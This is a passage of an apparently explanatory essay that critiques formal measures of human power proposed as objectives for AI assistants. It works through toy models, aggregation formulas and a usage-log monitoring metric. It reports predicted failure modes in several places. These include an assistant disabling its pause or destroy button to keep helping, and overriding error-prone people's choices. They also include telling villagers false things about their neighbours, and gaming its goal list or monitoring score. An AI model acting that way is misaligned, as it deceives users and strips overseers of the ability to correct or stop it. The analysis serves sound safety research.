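| Always works | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Works nine times in ten | 90% | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Works half the time | 50% | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| Wires crossed, and the person knows | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wires crossed, and the person never finds out | 0% | minus infinity | 1 bit |

Only individual power distinguishes the last two rows. Some values are negative because the table counts only the lamp's later position. Heitzig and Potham normally require the list to cover every state, including the present one, so that the person has always attained at least one goal and the score never falls below zero.

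They derive the formula from axioms, and each group of axioms fixes one part of it.

- Every goal counts alike, raising any capability raises power, a goal that stays the same doesn't affect comparisons, and unreachable goals add nothing. The formula must then add up one term per goal.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Each term must then grow faster and faster as C rises.
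- Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. The term must then be Cᶻ, with z above 1.
- If a person's life consists of two unconnected parts, the powers in the two parts add up. This requires the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham suggest z = 2 for symmetry. With this value, a person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits, and one who faces the same outcomes purely at random has −log₂ k bits. The formula for capability has a weaker basis, because its axioms allow many formulas and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

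The axiom that every goal counts equally is the hardest to accept. When all goals are certain, the formula just counts them, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule counts the options on a menu, and neither takes into account which goals or options matter.

### Adding up over people, time and risk

The next formula combines everyone's individual power at one moment into aggregate power:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−a × I).

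The sum has one term per person, and the parameter a sets the aversion to inequality. The formula follows mainly from two axioms. Adding an infinitely powerful person must leave the total unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total.

Suppose Ana can reach any of eight goals for certain and Ben can reach either of two. With a = 1, each person's term is 1 divided by their number of goals, so P is −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or 0.68 bits.

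| Change | Ana's power | Ben's power | Simple sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Ana can reach 16 goals | 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Ana can reach a million goals | 19.93 bits | 1 bit | 20.93 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Ben can reach three goals | 3 bits | 1.58 bits | 4.58 bits | 1.13 bits |
| Ana can reach a million goals, Ben only one | 19.93 bits | 0 bits | 19.93 bits | 0.00 bits |

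Giving Ben a third goal raises aggregate power more than giving Ana a million goals, and no gain for Ana can make up for taking away Ben's last choice. An assistant that maximized the simple sum would take that choice away if Ana gained more than Ben lost.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have two goals each. Taking one goal from the first person and giving the other two people five goals each lowers the sum inside the logarithm from 1.5 to 1.4, which raises aggregate power. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, who start with two goals each, cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if k is at most 2ᵃ − 1. For a thousand others, a has to be about 10, and for eight billion it has to be about 33. When a is that high, the score depends almost entirely on the least powerful people.

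The sum also creates a problem when the number of people can change. If a third person arrives with as much power as Ana, aggregate power falls from 0.68 to 0.42 bits, because every new person adds a positive term to the sum. If Ben instead died and dropped out of the sum, aggregate power would rise to 3 bits. Designers could keep the dead in the sum with zero power, which would remove the reason to let Ben die but not the reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect such questions of population ethics to arise in very large applications, but do not resolve them.

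Long-term power, L, covers the future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ δᵘ 2^(−c × P(sᵤ)))ʳ].

The sum runs over future times u, and δ is the AI's own discount factor. The parameter c sets the aversion to changes over time, and r sets the aversion to risk. With c and r at 1 and almost no discount, two years at 2 bits each score 1 bit, while a year at 1 bit and a year at 3 bits score 0.68. A gamble between 1 and 3 bits scores less than a guaranteed 2 bits. The axioms also allow formulas that are neutral about change and risk or that favour them, but Heitzig and Potham choose averse ones because they want the AI to avoid disempowering people.

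The order of the steps also matters. Because aggregate power ignores who has how much power, L is the same whether Ben is the weaker person every year or Ben and Ana take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime. Taking turns would then score higher if a is above 1, which seems fairer.

### Predictions proved in toy models

Heitzig and Potham use several small models to work out how an assistant that pursued L would behave. They assume that the assistant knows how its world works and how likely people are to make mistakes.

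In the first model, the assistant chooses how many options to offer. A person with rationality b, choosing from a menu of k options, picks the one they want with probability eᵇ/(eᵇ + k − 1), so longer menus lead to more mistakes. The best menu length is about (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1), which is 19 options when b = 3 and z = 2.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
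|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's assistant, unlike one that maximizes empowerment, eventually stops adding options to the menu. But at z = 2, the menu is still long enough that the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. Raising z to 3 cuts the menu to about ten options and raises the success rate to 69%. Most people would probably want a shorter, more reliable menu than z = 2 gives.

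In the second model, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. The assistant can require the person to repeat the command before it acts, and it starts again if the commands differ. With γ = 0.99, the capability for each goal is as follows.

| Confirmations required | Goal-attainment capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |
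| 3 | 0.941 |

The assistant therefore asks once. A second confirmation would catch a few more errors, but not enough to make up for the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not depend on the mistakes a person actually makes.

The measure in this model limits hoarding but does not remove it. Making a choice still uses it up. Someone with one voucher for any of eight treats has 3 bits, and none once they have had the treat. But an assistant that never let them use the voucher would reduce their capability for every treat to zero, so it has a reason to obey eventually. The calculation above assumes that the assistant cares only about the person's present power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the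 work, notes that an assistant that also cares about later power would ask for more confirmations, because delay keeps the choice open.

The third model concerns commitments. An assistant with two buttons can perform task A or task B. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess, so each task has a capability of one half and individual power is −1 bit. If the assistant performs A without offering a choice, power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who never makes mistakes has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with one perfectly rational person, an assistant never loses by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels, provided each button reliably leads to a different task.

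A less rational person fares worse. If they would press the correct labelled button less than 71% of the time, labelling the buttons scores below 0 bits, and the assistant scores higher by choosing a task for them. A measure that allows for human error can justify taking decisions away from the people who make the most errors.

The last model gives the assistant a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether the assistant runs. But a paused assistant gives no help. Suppose its help is worth d bits and the person would want it paused with probability p at each step. With the aversion parameters at 1 and almost no discount, the formula for L implies that the assistant leaves the pause button working only if

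p × (2ᵈ − 1) < 1.

The limit is a one-in-seven chance of a pause at each step if the help is worth 3 bits, and about one in a thousand if it is worth 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's example gives a looser limit of about one in eleven for 10 bits, but their proof uses the number of bits where the formula for L requires 2 raised to that number. Under either calculation, the more useful the assistant is, or believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused.

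The assistant has more reason to disable the destroy button than the pause button, because destruction ends its help permanently. If the help is worth 3 bits, the person wants a pause 5% of the time and δ is 0.99, the assistant disables the destroy button unless the chance of its use is below about one in 2,000 per step. This is a serious flaw, since people most need the button when the assistant's model is wrong, and the assistant uses that same model to decide whether to disable it. Heitzig and Potham suggest building into the model some chance that the assistant will break down or turn against people. They propose this mainly to stop people from becoming dependent on the assistant, but it should also raise the buttons' value in the model.

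### Predictions without a proof

Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize that the assistant will follow social norms that help people reach their goals, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people make plans expecting others to follow them. They expect it to split resources equally unless power rises very steeply with wealth. They also expect it to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone it thinks likely to use them, and to be even stricter about the means of harming others.

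Some of the hypotheses are unwelcome. An assistant that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose a village shares a well, and each household will save water only if it expects the others to do so. If most households would not save water, telling everyone that their neighbours are doing so could protect the well and raise everybody's capabilities. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant for any gap between people's beliefs about others and its own predictions. That would remove the incentive to lie on this one subject, but it would also add another term whose weight someone has to choose.

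In a small experiment in the 2025 version, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid, and the assistant's formula treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but an assistant that maximized empowerment would have had the same reason to open the door. The experiment had one person and no buttons, so it did not test the fairness formula or any of the predictions above.

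### Who chooses the goals

Individual power depends on a list of goals, and the choice of goals can decide the result. Suppose the list contains living with one's family, good health, a home, satisfying work and hearing music. Someone who can reach all five has 2.32 bits, and someone who can only hear music has 0 bits. If the list instead counts each of 1,000 songs as a separate goal, the first person can reach 1,004 goals and the second can reach 1,000. The difference between them falls to 0.006 bits, although the second person still lacks family, health, a home and satisfying work.

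Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this kind of distortion arises because some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to drop the separate list of goals and treat every possible continuation of the present situation as a goal. But the assistant then disables the doors again, because the board of useless switches scores higher. Over three steps without discounting, a person with working switches can bring about 585 different continuations, counting shorter ones, for a score of 9.19 bits. A person with working doors can bring about 28, for a score of 4.81 bits.

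The repair therefore works only if somebody leaves the pointless goals off the list or merges them, which requires judging what matters. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals, which would at least avoid guessing what a particular person wants. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it and updating the weights from experience. The more the assistant learned, the more it would resemble an ordinary assistant that infers what its user wants. Either way, the measure depends on values again, but people can inspect and dispute them, which is an advantage over a channel capacity.

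Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an AI that maximizes attainment could game the choice of its own goals if it can influence the list, for example by adopting one on which people already score well.

### Giving duplicate lives less weight

Heitzig and Potham's sum has a separate term for each person, however similar their lives are. Heyman (2021), in *Information Utilitarianism*, argues that similarity should matter when we add up happiness. Standard utilitarianism sums everyone's happiness and subtracts their suffering. Heyman worries that a very powerful AI maximizing this total would make people alike, because pleasing people who all want the same things takes fewer resources. A society of only hearing people, or only deaf people, would not need to accommodate two ways of communicating. At the extreme, the AI would design one optimally happy life and fill the universe with copies.

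Heyman's proposal assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, rather than by what it is made of. On this view, an experience is a kind of information, so it has a shortest complete description. Heyman suggests measuring that description's length with something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Happy experiences would then be measured together by the length of the shortest program that produces all of them.

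Suppose a happy life takes a million bits to describe. Two very different lives take about two million. A billion identical lives take only about 30 bits more than one, because the description only has to add "repeat a billion times". The AI would therefore gain almost nothing from copies and would have a reason to preserve different cultures and species.

Heyman also considers a version for people who doubt that the intensity of a feeling equals its information content. It multiplies the total intensity by the lives' joint information and divides by the sum of the information in each life separately. Two identical lives with an intensity of 10 each score 20 × 1/2, or 10, so the second life still adds nothing.

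The same discount applies to suffering, as Heyman admits. If someone is torturing two people in the same way, the second victim's pain adds almost nothing to the total. An AI might then spare one person an unusual ordeal rather than spare a thousand others a common one. Discounting only happiness would avoid this, but it would still imply that when two people have nearly identical happy lives, the death of one is hardly a loss.

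Complexity is also a poor measure of the kind of variety people value. Random data has the longest descriptions, so on the simpler version, an AI could raise the score by adding meaningless detail to happy experiences, such as a different pattern of static in the corner of each person's vision. Heyman's objection to mass-produced happiness is reasonable, but the proposal would reward mass-producing complexity instead.

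### Soft maximization and constraints

If every version of the measure has flaws, designers can limit how hard the AI pursues it. Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximization, in which the AI usually but not always picks the action with the highest score. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(m × Q), where Q is the action's score (the long-term power expected after it) and m sets how strongly the AI maximizes. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the AI is twice as likely to choose it when m = 1 and 32 times as likely when m = 5.

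Heitzig and Potham present the choice of m as a compromise between two risks. The AI is more likely to take actions that the measure correctly identifies as harmful if m is low, and more likely to exploit errors in the measure if m is high.

Soft maximization helps most when the measure's errors are small, because large errors still sway the AI's choices. The board of switches had 5.3 bits more empowerment than the doors, so with m = 1 the AI would choose the board about 39 times as often. Soft maximization also leaves some chance of terrible actions. An action that scores 10 bits worse than the only alternative still happens about once in a thousand decisions, which is far too often for an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day.

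A constraint is another option. The AI pursues some other aim, such as helping its user with a request, but may take only actions that do not reduce human power in the long run. With r = 1, Heitzig and Potham permit an action if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−c × P(s)) / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value if aggregate power stays at its present level forever, and lower values are better. An AI under this constraint gains nothing by pushing power ever higher, so it has no reason to build boards of switches.

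Suppose four people can each reach eight goals, which gives an aggregate power of 1 bit with a = 1. An action has a 90% chance of permanently doubling everyone's goals, for 2 bits, and a 10% chance of permanently leaving everyone with one goal, for −2 bits. Average power would rise from 1 to 1.6 bits. But with c = 1, the action fails the test because 0.9 × 2⁻² + 0.1 × 2², or 0.625, exceeds 2⁻¹, or 0.5. This is sensible, although the same gamble would pass if the chance of disaster were one in 16. Raising c to 2 lowers the acceptable chance to about one in 85. No axiom determines the parameters, so anyone who finds that chance still too high has to set them by deciding which risks are acceptable.

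Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint may leave the AI with no permitted action, for example if a drought is reducing everyone's power whatever the AI does. Using up a voucher also lowers power, so a strict constraint could stop the assistant from helping people make choices they want to make. And because the constraint applies to aggregate power, it can permit one person's loss if enough other people gain.

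### Monitoring with the satisfaction floor

The most modest use of such a measure is to monitor a system trained for something else. An evaluator can calculate the satisfaction floor of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues from usage records in five steps.

1. List N possible goals, which may overlap, and divide the records into sessions in which each user pursues one of them.
2. Find the efficacy, e, which is the share of sessions in which the user attained the goal they were pursuing.
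3. Find the specificity, K, which is the average number of listed goals satisfied in a session, intended or not.
4. Divide K by N to get q, the rate at which a goal picked at random would be satisfied.
5. Calculate e log₂(e/q) + (1 − e) log₂[(1 − e)/(1 − q)].

The result is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that outcomes carry about what people were trying to do. The bound is zero when users attain their own goals exactly as often as chance would predict. The table gives the bound for a system with eight goals.

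| Efficacy | Goals satisfied per session | Rate by chance | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 12.5% | 2.25 bits |
| 60% | 1 | 12.5% | 0.91 bits |
| 90% | 6 | 75% | 0.10 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 12.5% | 0.19 bits |

A fall from the first row to the second would be a sign to an evaluator that users are losing control. In the third row, the system satisfies most goals whatever people do, so the floor is low even though users nearly always get what they want.

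In the last row, users never get what they want, but the floor is still above zero because outcomes that consistently miss a goal also carry information about it. For the drinks machine from the last section, the floor is higher when someone has swapped its wires (0.86 bits) than when it works (0.65 bits). An evaluator therefore has to check whether efficacy is above or below the chance rate before interpreting the floor.

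An AI rewarded for the floor could raise its score by swapping the wires, which is one reason to use the floor as a monitor and not a training signal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more general reason: "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". An AI in training could learn to raise its score by influencing how evaluators label goals or divide up sessions, without benefiting users.

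Even when used only for monitoring, the floor covers only the goals on the list and depends on accurate labels, including a record of what each user wanted. It is also based on the assumption that people pursue every goal equally often. If a system stops supporting half the goals and users stop pursuing them, efficacy in the remaining sessions can return to 90% even though people can now do much less. An evaluator can guard against this by regularly testing every goal on the original list, including those that users no longer ask for.
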